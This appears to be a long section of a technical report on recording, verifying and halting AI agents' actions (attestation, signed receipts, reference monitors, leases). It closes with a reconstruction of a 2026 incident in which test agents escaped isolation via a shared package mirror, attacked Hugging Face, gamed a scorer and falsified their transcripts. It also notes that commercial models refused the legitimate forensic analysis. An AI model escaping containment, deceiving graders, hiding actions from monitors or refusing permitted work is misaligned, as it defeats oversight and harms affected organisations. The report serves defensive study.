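The result does not guarantee that the recorder will behave correctly afterwards. An approved recorder can have a bug. If H1 did not measure the configuration too, the recorder can also run with audit rules that omit file deletions. An intruder can change the kernel in memory after it starts. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note that a machine's state may change immediately after it produces evidence.

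The random number doesn't solve this either, because the signature can be much newer than the measurements. Suppose H1 starts on Monday, and on Thursday the agent connects, gains administrator rights and stops the recorder at 16:02. If the verifier requests evidence at 16:05, H1 can return a fresh signature over Monday's measurements, and they will match. To notice that the recorder had stopped, the overseer would need heartbeats from it or new measurements taken while H1 is running.

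Measuring a program also shows little about what it does with its input. H1 could measure the Python interpreter correctly while the agent piped an unknown script into it.

Attestation is more useful when combined with signatures. A separate service could release a signing key to H1's recorder only after checking the recorder's measurements. A valid signature would then suggest that approved software wrote the entry, provided the recorder kept the key away from the agent. Trusted components can also hold the log itself. According to *Right to History* (2026), earlier researchers added a small append-only log to the trusted part of each server in a replicated system. The system could then tolerate faults in half of its servers instead of a third, with an overhead of about 4%. That system didn't run agents, so the figure is only a rough guide to the overhead an attested agent log might add.

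### Receipts signed by the agent's side or the service

Several recent proposals use signed receipts to record each action an agent takes. In *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025), a software layer signs a receipt whenever the agent queries a service, edits a file or calls a tool. Other agents then compare these receipts with the agent's explanations. According to the paper, the signatures prevent anyone without the key from inserting a fake receipt. But the key is on the agent's side, so an intruder who controlled that side could sign false receipts or skip the receipt.

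Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, moves the key to the service that receives the call. In this design, called Sello, the upload of one cleaned file would work as follows:

1. The agent presents a token that includes its owner's public encryption key. The token issuer's signature covers that key, so the agent can't substitute another.
2. The storage service performs the upload and writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and response, the result and the time.
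3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and sends it to a public Merkle log with outside witnesses.
4. The owner later searches the log for a hash of the token, checks each signature and inclusion proof, and decrypts the receipts.

An attacker who took over the agent or H0 could not forge these receipts. The overseer could also use the hash of the request to check that the service received the same file H0 sent. An intruder who steals the service's signing key can put any time in a forged receipt, but can't choose when the log adds it. So once the service has announced the theft, owners use the log's time to decide which receipts to reject.

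Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds of processor time on a laptop, and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. A receipt takes up 467 bytes, whatever the size of the file. For 412 uploads, that is about 0.19 seconds of work for the service, 0.12 seconds for the owner and 192 KB of receipts. A service handling 1,000 calls a second would use nearly half of a processor core to create receipts. The test used a simulated log on the same machine, so these figures exclude the time to reach a public log. A service could send its receipts in the background after answering the agent.

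Figuera compares Sello with seven other schemes and finds that none has all four of Sello's main properties. In most of them, the agent, its platform or a gateway the operator controls does the signing. Figuera chose the criteria to describe Sello, so it is unsurprising that Sello meets them all. The comparison also seems too harsh on Signet, a tool for MCP servers. The table gives Signet no credit for signing by the receiving service, although the text describes a version in which the MCP server signs with its own key.

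A valid receipt doesn't show that the owner has received every receipt. A log that holds twenty matching receipts could return ten, and all ten would pass every check. To guard against omissions, the owner can download the whole log, use several logs, or require the operator to sign a statement that the results are complete. Crosby and Wallach's design offers something stronger than a signed statement, because the log returns a proof that its search results are complete.

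H0's records list 412 upload calls, so if the overseer counts only 411 receipts, one is missing. H0 has no such list for the night job. If the storage service produced no receipt for the 2 a.m. deletion, the overseer would have no list to show that one was missing.

A dishonest service can also sign a false receipt, or sign two receipts for one call. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if their contents match and their times fall within the same second. This misses a duplicate with a later time, and it would merge the receipts of two genuine, identical calls made in the same second. The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

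### Separating the recorder from what it records

The weakness of agent-side receipts applies to any log that an agent can influence. In the dataset rebuild, three kinds of system could write a record of what the agent did:

| Who writes the record | What it is best placed to show | What the agent needs in order to falsify it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process, in H0's transcript | The agent's stated reasoning and the tool calls it made | Control of its own output, or write access to the file | Anything the agent's software doesn't report |
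| The host, in H1's audit log | Processes and file changes on H1 | Administrator rights on H1 | Activity on other machines, and possibly everything after a takeover |
| A separate system, such as a recording proxy or the storage service | The requests that reached it | Access to another machine or organisation | Anything that took another route, and usually the reason for a request |

A recorder is least secure inside the agent's process, because anything that controls the agent's software also controls what the recorder reports. The transcript also needs protection after the session, as the altered transcripts in the July 2026 incident show.

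A recorder on the host is harder to falsify because the agent must first gain administrator rights. *Right to History* puts its recorder there and logs the agent's actions in a Merkle tree. Figuera notes that this suits an owner who controls the hardware, whereas many agents run on someone else's. For `clean.sh`, only the host recorder, of the three, can also record file changes on H1's disk, so an overseer can't replace it with a proxy.

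Zhao reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues that compares the first and last of these positions. They introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The hash chain could not detect any event that the harness left out before adding the next entry, because the remaining entries still formed a consistent chain. The outside log's perfect score is less certain to hold elsewhere, since a method that catches 90% of such faults would still catch all 28 about 5% of the time.

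Zhao proves a general version of this result by comparing two possible histories. Suppose a company claims that its agent deleted no dataset without approval, and an auditor has only a log that the agent's side wrote and signed. In one history the claim is true, and in the other the agent made one unapproved deletion and left it out of the log. The auditor would receive the same log with the same valid signatures in both, and so can't conclude that the claim is true. An outside checkpoint of the log doesn't help, because the deletion was never in the log.

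Disproving the claim takes less evidence than proving it. One authenticated record of a deletion is enough if no approval on a complete list covers it. The proof assumes that outside systems accurately record whatever reaches them, and an overseer would have to establish this separately for each system.

An extra entry in the outside record may not show whether the agent was responsible. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent might have sent the fourth by another route, its log might have dropped an entry, or a person might have used the account. Zhao calls the case "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender.

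The deletion on the storage service could end the same way, because the service's log identifies only the shared account. To support the company's claim about its agent, the service would have to log every deletion and identify the agent behind each request. The overseer would also need the full list of approvals for that night.

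## Stopping work that has already left the machine

Suppose the storage service's log shows at 2:05 a.m. that the night job is deleting last year's dataset. The log doesn't stop the job, even if its entries are genuine and identify the agent. To save the remaining files, the overseer has to end the program on H2 or get the storage service to reject its requests.

### The reference monitor

A standard design for refusing requests comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

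- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it on every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson found that a Honeywell operating system of the time failed all three requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the reference monitor didn't help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and people had repeatedly broken into it.

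A hook on H0 that checks the agent's tool calls can be small, but it runs only once per tool call, so it doesn't check the files that `clean.sh` opens on H1. If the agent can edit the hook's configuration, the hook also fails the requirement about tampering.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the related principle of *complete mediation* in its section *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. Under this principle, a system must check authority on every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. Designers should be sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. H2's scheduler reuses a result in this way if it checks at 16:10 that the agent may submit the job, then starts the job at 2 a.m. without checking again.

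### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Write P(σ) if a rule allows the sequence of steps σ. An enforceable rule must meet three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs the program might have made.
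- If it forbids a partial run τ, it forbids every continuation: ¬P(τ) ⇒ ¬P(τσ) for every σ. The program might stop after τ, so the monitor can't count on a later step to put things right.
- If it forbids a run σ, it already forbids some finite beginning of it: ¬P(σ) ⇒ ¬P(σ[..i]) for some i, where σ[..i] is the first i steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which state that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state, where it allows everything. Once the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a "file read" state, where it halts the program if it tries to send a message.

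Halting a program can prevent an action, but it can't make the program perform one. In the dataset rebuild, a monitor could use halting to enforce "delete the old dataset only after the new one is complete", but not "the new dataset will be ready by 6 a.m."

Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor observes every relevant step and can stop the program from taking further steps. Suppose H0's monitor forbids uploads once any program has read the raw file with the phone numbers. `clean.sh` reads that file on H1, so H0's monitor stays in its starting state and allows the upload. From H0, this run looks the same as one in which the script skipped the file. The monitor must therefore make the same decision in both runs, either allowing the forbidden upload or blocking the permitted one.

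A cautious overseer could forbid every upload that follows an SSH session. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but may block harmless runs. Here the stricter rule would block the rebuild itself, which uploads files that came from H1.

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish steps a monitor can prevent from steps it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A rule is enforceable only if every violation happens at a step the monitor can prevent. For example, a monitor can block logins for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse a login. But it can't guarantee that a system answers each request within three time units, because the violation happens when the clock ticks.

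H0's monitor can stop the agent from submitting the night job, but once the job is submitted, it can't stop the deletions ten hours later. A rule against those deletions has to be enforced either by checking the job description at 16:10 or by the storage service at 2 a.m. Schneider suggests giving each machine in a distributed system its own monitor, which is simplest when every step relevant to a rule happens on one machine. For example, the storage service could enforce "the night job may not delete last year's dataset" on its own. The rule about phone numbers is harder to enforce because H0's monitor needs information from H1.

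### A gateway as the only way out

Mishra and Sharad use a gateway to record the grant behind each call. A gateway can also refuse calls, but the operator has to make it the only route from the agent's machines to outside services.

One part of this is a network rule that lets H0, H1 and H2 open outgoing connections only to the gateway, which forwards traffic only to listed destinations. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend listing what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. A mistake in a list of permitted destinations tends to block legitimate work, so someone soon notices, whereas a missing entry in a list of forbidden ones can go unnoticed for years.

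A list of allowed destinations is coarse, because one that includes the storage service also includes other customers' buckets on that service. The gateway therefore also has to check the bucket and the operation, which requires it to read the decrypted request.

The gateway can also hold the credentials. The agent sends its request without a key, and the gateway checks the request, adds the key and forwards it. If the agent finds another route to the storage service, the service will reject its request because it has no key. This offers no protection if the outside service accepts anonymous uploads, or if the agent finds someone else's key on H1.

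The gateway can hold the riskiest calls until a person approves them. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this control to a bank's safe-deposit box that takes two keys. If different people hold the keys, no single accident or deception is enough to open it. The approval must cover the exact request. If the agent can still edit a batch job's description after a person approves it, the job that runs may not be the one the person read. The gateway can store a hash of the approved description and refuse to forward any description that doesn't match.

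When a request arrives at 2 a.m., every approver may be asleep. Refusing by default is safer, but the user may then have to wait until morning for the dataset.

### Routes through shared services

The gateway can block a call only if the call has no other route out, and shared internal services often provide one. Suppose H1 can't connect to the internet but can connect to a package mirror, an internal server that downloads software from the internet and keeps copies for the whole organisation. If the mirror fetches from any address a client names, or has a flaw that lets clients misuse it, H1 can reach the internet through the mirror and bypass the gateway. Shared storage and build servers can create a slower route, where a program on H1 leaves data or instructions that a machine with internet access picks up later.

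Saltzer and Schroeder warn that every mechanism shared by several users could carry information between them, and advise designers to keep shared mechanisms to a minimum. Anderson saw a similar weakness in early military networks. Computers accepted each other's messages on the doubtful assumption that the other machine was secure, so a malicious user who controlled one machine could compromise the whole network.

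An operator can check on paper whether the gateway is the only route from H1 to the internet. The operator draws an arrow from each machine to every machine that will act on its requests or pick up what it leaves, then deletes the gateway and looks for a remaining path. If the path through the mirror remains, the gateway is not the only route. Some remaining paths may be harmless, since the mirror might fetch only from one trusted source, but they give the operator a list of services to examine. This test can't find a connection that the operator doesn't know about.

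The operator can close the path by sending the mirror's traffic through the gateway and limiting it to named sources. The gateway would receive those requests from the mirror, so it couldn't apply rules specific to the agent unless the mirror passed on the agent's identity. A separate mirror for agents avoids that problem but is one more server to maintain.

### Killing the agent's process

After an alert, the overseer can kill the agent's process on H0, which ends the agent's loop and prevents further tool calls. The overseer can also kill the processes the agent started on H0, including the SSH client. But H0's operating system can't send a signal to `clean.sh`, because that process runs on H1.

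If the connection breaks, what happens to the script on H1 depends on how the agent started it. If the session had a terminal, H1 normally sends its programs a hang-up signal, which ends most of them unless the agent used `nohup`. Agents commonly run a single command without a terminal, in which case the script usually continues until it tries to print to the closed connection. `clean.sh` prints its only line at the end, so it could clean all 412 files before then.

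The night job has no connection to H0 that could break, so H2's scheduler will still start it at 2 a.m.

| Overseer's action | Agent on H0 | `clean.sh` on H1 | Night job on H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the agent's process on H0 | Stops | Often continues | Unaffected |
| Kill every process in the agent's session on H1 | Continues, and may log in again | Stops, but any work it handed to the service manager continues | Unaffected |
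| Cancel the job through H2's scheduler | Continues, and may submit the job again | Unaffected | Stops or never starts, but jobs it submitted may continue |
| Refuse to renew the job's storage credential | Unaffected, if it has its own credential | Unaffected | Loses access to storage when the credential expires, but continues on H2 |

The overseer should stop the agent before cleaning up the other machines, or the agent may treat the interruption as a fault and restart the work.

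### Cancelling a job and its children

Cancelling the night job requires its job number, which is in H0's transcript. If an administrator instead kills the program directly on H2, the scheduler may treat this as a crash and restart the job automatically, as many schedulers can.

The night job may also have submitted jobs of its own. The scheduler can cancel these only if it records which job submitted which, and even then it can miss some. Suppose the night job has submitted jobs B and C. The scheduler lists them and starts cancelling, but B submits job D just after the scheduler made its list, so D is never cancelled. To prevent this, the scheduler can first mark the night job as cancelled and refuse any new job whose chain of parents leads back to it. The list of descendants then can't grow while the scheduler works through it.

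This protection covers only jobs in the scheduler's own records. If B submitted work to another organisation's system, that system would have to accept a cancellation request and apply it to any further jobs. Revoking the agent's authority can also affect jobs outside those records. If each child job runs under a grant derived from the agent's original one, an overseer can revoke the original, and every service that checks the chain of grants will refuse the child jobs' requests too.

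Disabling the shared account on H2 would stop the agent's job, but also every other team's nightly work, so an overseer who is only fairly sure that something is wrong may hesitate to do it. Giving each job its own credential would make acting on a doubtful alert much less disruptive.

### Checking whether a credential is still valid

Revocation takes effect only when notice of it reaches the service. The storage service can quickly check a signed token's signature and expiry time by itself, but if it never contacts the authorization server, it will accept a revoked token until the token expires.

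With *token introspection*, the service sends the token to the authorization server to check its status (Richer, 2015, *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*). The reply contains a field, `active`, which is false if the token has expired or someone has revoked it. Checking the token for each of 412 uploads would take 412 queries. If the uploads took seven minutes and the service kept each answer for five minutes, it would need only two queries.

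The drawback is that a revoked token could keep working for up to five minutes. Richer warns of this window, forbids services from caching an answer past the token's stated expiry, and suggests that highly sensitive systems not cache answers.

The authorization server can also send a message when it revokes access. The OpenID Foundation (2025) has approved final standards for such messages, including the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, which has an event for a revoked session. The OpenID Foundation says the profile covers "robotic users" as well as people, but it is meant for organisations that have agreed to cooperate. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* describes what a receiver can do after an event arrives, which leaves the response to the receiver. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) doesn't require products to support every use case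 it lists. An overseer should therefore test whether the storage provider cuts off a running job when it receives the event, or only refuses new sessions.

### Leases

Messages can get lost, and an intruder might block them, but a *lease* ends without a message. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights for a limited time.

Leases were designed for workstations that keep copies of files from a central server. The server might grant a workstation a ten-second lease on a file, promising not to change it in that time without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes or the network fails, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change. The Andrew file system relied on the server to notify workstations of changes. If the server couldn't reach a workstation, that workstation might use an outdated file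 for up to ten minutes, until it next checked with the server.

Leases also offer a way around the problem with deadlines that Basin and colleagues identified. An overseer on H0 can't enforce "the night job stops within five minutes of an alert", because the violation happens when time passes, and the overseer can't prevent that. But the storage service can enforce "refuse any request made more than five minutes after the last renewal", because it can block requests and only needs to observe the clock. If the overseer stops renewing the lease when an alert comes, the job loses access to storage within five minutes, even if nobody can reach H2.

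Gray and Cheriton assume that the holder follows the rules. An agent or a compromised machine might not, so the service has to check the expiry itself. If its clock is two minutes slow, the service will accept a five-minute credential for seven minutes.

A lease also limits only the actions that require it, and `clean.sh` needs no storage credential to overwrite files on H1's disk. For a lease to stop the script, H1 would have to run a program that the agent can't control and that kills the session's processes when renewals stop.

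### A 60-minute credential and a five-minute credential

Suppose the night job's credential lasts 60 minutes and nobody can revoke it. If the job obtained the credential just before an alert, it can continue for almost an hour. If the credential lasts five minutes instead, the overseer can end the job's access within five minutes by refusing the next renewal. When alerts arrive at random times between renewals, the job keeps its access after an alert for an average of 30 minutes with the 60-minute credential and 2.5 minutes with the five-minute one.

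The number of files this saves depends on how fast the job works. Suppose last year's dataset has 400 files and the job deletes one a second, starting as soon as it gets a new credential. Deleting them all takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds. With the 60-minute credential, the job finishes long before the credential expires, even if the alert is immediate. The five-minute credential expires after the job has deleted 300 files, so 100 survive.

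A slow alert can remove this advantage. If the storage log reaches the overseer five minutes late, 300 files are already gone and the job needs only another 100 seconds. Refusing the renewal saves files only if it falls due within those 100 seconds, which has a one in three chance if the deletions began at a random point between renewals. OpenAI's aim of notifying staff within 30 minutes would be too slow for either credential. Short credential lifetimes therefore help most when software can refuse a renewal without waiting for a person.

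Short-lived credentials also cause more accidental stops. A six-hour job needs 5 renewals with hourly credentials and 71 with five-minute ones. If one renewal in a thousand fails at random, the job has a 0.5% chance of losing access with hourly credentials and a 6.9% chance with five-minute ones. Retrying fixes most isolated failures, but not an outage. If the authorization server is down for six minutes and jobs renew only at the last moment, every job with a five-minute credential stops, compared with about one in ten jobs with hourly credentials.

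Jobs can reduce this risk by renewing early. A job that renews its five-minute credential every minute always has at least four minutes left, so it can survive a brief outage. But it also keeps access for four to five minutes after the overseer decides to refuse renewal, which raises the average wait from 2.5 minutes to 4.5. An operator could instead let the storage service accept expired credentials during outages, but then an intruder who caused an outage could keep a refused job running.

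Frequent renewals also add traffic, though perhaps not much. Gray and Cheriton estimated that, for unshared files, ten-second leases would raise a file server's total traffic by 4.5% over leases that never expired. Their figures come from file caching on 1980s workstations, so operators would have to take their own measurements for credentials.

### Stopping and undoing

Saltzer and Schroeder recognised that withdrawing access immediately can severely disrupt someone who is using it. Stopping a job can also leave the system in a state that the job would have corrected. For example, if the night job turns off backups to save time and the overseer stops it before it turns them back on, backups stay off.

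A job that replaces a dataset can write the new version under a new name and switch to it in one step when it is complete. The overseer can then stop the job at any moment without leaving colleagues with a half-replaced dataset.

Undoing effects that have already happened depends on arrangements made earlier. If the storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days and the job's credential can't purge them, the overseer can restore the 300 files. Without old versions or backups, they are lost. Restoring the files doesn't correct work that used the damaged dataset in the meantime. If a colleague's program ran at 2:30 and based a report on the 100 files it found, someone has to find that report and redo it.

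A sent message is harder to undo. Suppose the agent emails the phone numbers to an outside address. The overseer can disable the agent's email account and ask the recipient to delete the message, but can't make sure no copy remains. A mail gateway could hold every outgoing message for ten minutes, which would let the overseer cancel this one if the alert came in time. It would also delay every legitimate message.

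People can review only so many requests carefully, so operators should require approval mainly for actions that nobody can reverse. In the dataset rebuild, the agent could write new files to private storage without asking, but would need a person's approval to delete anything permanently or send data outside the organisation.

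## Two incidents of 2026, reconstructed from several organisations' records

In a real incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, partly through services that belonged to neither company. For a week after the attack ended, neither company knew that the other had records of it. The investigators had neither of the advantages in the dataset rebuild, where one organisation owns three of the machines and knows which agent it is looking for.

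The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in containers that it intended to isolate from the internet. The containers could download software through Artifactory, a package mirror that many of them shared. OpenAI reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks remain unsolved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, left each other messages on Artifactory, and eventually exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

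### What each company knew, and when

OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face began. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down, responders followed a second alert to an unauthorised administrator account on the Artifactory server. They replaced the server, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered.

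| Date | Organisation | Evidence | Conclusion or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | Alert about scanning inside its research network | An ExploitGym run caused it and could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI | Alert after an outage; an unauthorised administrator account | Intruding agents controlled Artifactory, so OpenAI rebuilt it |
| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | Signals from several security tools | An intruder had reached production systems, and Hugging Face cut off its access |
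| 16 July | Hugging Face | More than 17,000 recorded events | It publicly blamed an autonomous agent system, model unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's public disclosure | It asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Alert about unusual calls from Artifactory's accounts | Agents had entered OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | Both | Matching credentials, a hostname and an outside account | The two companies were investigating the same agents |

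An agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. The alert that eventually led OpenAI to the attack came nearly eight days later, at 12:03 on 19 July, and concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure. If the agents had left that infrastructure alone after 13 July, OpenAI might not have learned of its role until someone at Hugging Face followed up the hostname. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) wrote that if OpenAI was fully unaware of its agents' activities, its ability to monitor them is in doubt. The alert of 27 June suggests a different weakness, because the records that day were good enough to identify the run but people decided to let it continue.

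### How the companies matched their evidence

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders examined files they had preserved from an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had found a publicly available credential for the account and used it to store files there. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. It had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this routine request.

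The matching credentials were weak evidence on their own, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on public pages, where another intruder could have found them too. Another intruder could also have found the Organization 1 account, although two unrelated intruders would be unlikely to choose both the same credentials and the same account. The hostname was probably the strongest evidence, because it belonged to OpenAI's internal server and an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use it.

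The companies had no shared trace. Their evidence showed that they were investigating the same incident, but not which agent's action had caused which effect at Hugging Face.

They might have made the match sooner. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack without listing the hostnames or accounts involved. A victim has good reasons to withhold such details during an investigation. But if Hugging Face had shared the Organization 1 account name privately with AI companies, OpenAI could have searched its transcripts for it that day.

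### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Schneier (2026) quotes the account's summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

Much of the reconstruction relies on logs from a machine that neither company owned. A customer of the cloud company Modal was running an unsecured program on it, which the agents took over and used as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from this machine. It then matched the commands in them with entries in its own platform's logs. For actions that appear in both, Hugging Face could connect what the agents sent, which it knew only from the recovered logs, with what happened on its servers.

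According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by a technology company, 7,677 of the actions took place on 11 July alone, an average of one every 11 seconds. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them at the time. The agents had also disguised many of their commands. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team recovered after decoding, because the rest were logged in a form that a simple monitor couldn't read.

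Hugging Face used language models for most of the decoding and analysis. It first tried commercial models, including Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in-house. The work took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected.

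The figure of 17,600 counts only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* provided an independent check. Its authors include three people from a startup whose product the agents had tried to use in June. They found chains of links that the agents had created on a public link-shortening service, and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from them. Hugging Face had not known of these links, but said that the code duplicated what it already had. This is encouraging evidence that its records of activity through the link shortener are complete, although Hugging Face made the comparison itself. It is weak evidence about activity that took other routes.

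### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders examine its records. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days on site over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

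The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out how incomplete this was, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from the two models involved that mentioned the message board's location, and supplied 1,196, some of which it had already supplied.

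The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

Hugging Face had inferred from the commands that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded instead that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

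#### Reliance on AI analysis

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an agent's attempt to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, but did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive.

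GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack, though about 95% of the agents involved ran on the other, an internal research model. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have. The message counts are probably more reliable than the accounts of why particular agents acted, because another team could recount the messages with different software, whereas the accounts depend much more on which passages GPT-5.6 Sol highlighted.

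#### Objections to the terms

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published text. The agreed questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment beyond the credits. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

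Commentators had wanted more than these terms allowed. Forlini contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points that OpenAI published the next day. noze listed independent forensic confirmation of the intrusion as still missing. The METR and Redwood investigation doesn't provide it because the extent of the compromise was out of scope. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI's lawyers.

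The cut-off date also matters because the investigators had no transcripts of the activity between 13 and 19 July in which agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's own infrastructure. That access could have let the agents alter older records.

### Which agent did what

Hugging Face's summary refers throughout to "the agent", as if there had been only one. According to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, even one of the outside investigators initially expected something much smaller, either a few agents that had escaped separately or one agent with several subagents.

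OpenAI had given many research containers the same Artifactory credential, which made it hard to tell which agent had sent a request. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI stopped giving this credential to new workloads. The agents then found a way to post messages without logging in, which left even less to identify them.

The same thing happened with Hugging Face's credentials. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working user credentials and posted them on the message board. After that, a request using one of them could have come from its owner or from any agent that had read the post. The network address helped little, because many requests came from the Modal customer's machine. For later commands, the agents and the compromised servers exchanged data through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, so there was no direct connection between them to record.

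OpenAI said in July that its models had broken into four accounts on four publicly available services. The agents also sent requests through a website that takes screenshots and another that developers use to test web requests. Any of these intermediary services may hold logs that could fill gaps in the record.

Wijk and colleagues identified agents through the message board instead. Agents signed their messages with names they had chosen, such as PHASEONE10841. Because any agent could sign another's name, the investigators also drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the actions that posted them. They estimate that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

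Identifying which agent acted did not settle who, if anyone, had authorised the action. The agents' instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw, so nobody had authorised an attack on Hugging Face. But agents gave each other assignments on the message board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that led back to a single coordinator, PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a redaction). Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. These assignments help explain why an agent joined in, but they were not delegations in the sense used for the shared account on H2, because the coordinator had no authority to pass on.

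### The falsified transcripts

The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had used the permitted flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, but the belief gave them a reason to falsify the record, and some learned to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another.

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of their transcripts, or about 7%. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". Every falsification they found was a small test like this one.

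The true share is probably higher. The search missed several cases that the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that founded the message board. It would also be less likely to find careful falsifications than obvious ones. Wijk and colleagues argue that agents would have needed many intermediate attempts before they could hide large falsifications completely, and they saw no such attempts. Their argument seems reasonable for the period they covered.

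OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI means that nobody edited the logs. The harness might have accurately saved output that was already false, in which case a monitor that read the log would still have been misled about which command ran. Alternatively, OpenAI's monitors may use a separate record that the investigators didn't receive. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before they published, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so the public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

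Tamper-evident storage would have preserved the false output unchanged. A separate process record could have exposed it, but only if the recorder ran outside both the container and the virtual machine, because agents had gained administrator rights on the virtual machine by 9 July.

The agents' reasoning was a better source than their tool calls. OpenAI and the outside investigators both found that agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents wanted to disguise their reasoning, perhaps because the agents assumed the scorer wouldn't read it.

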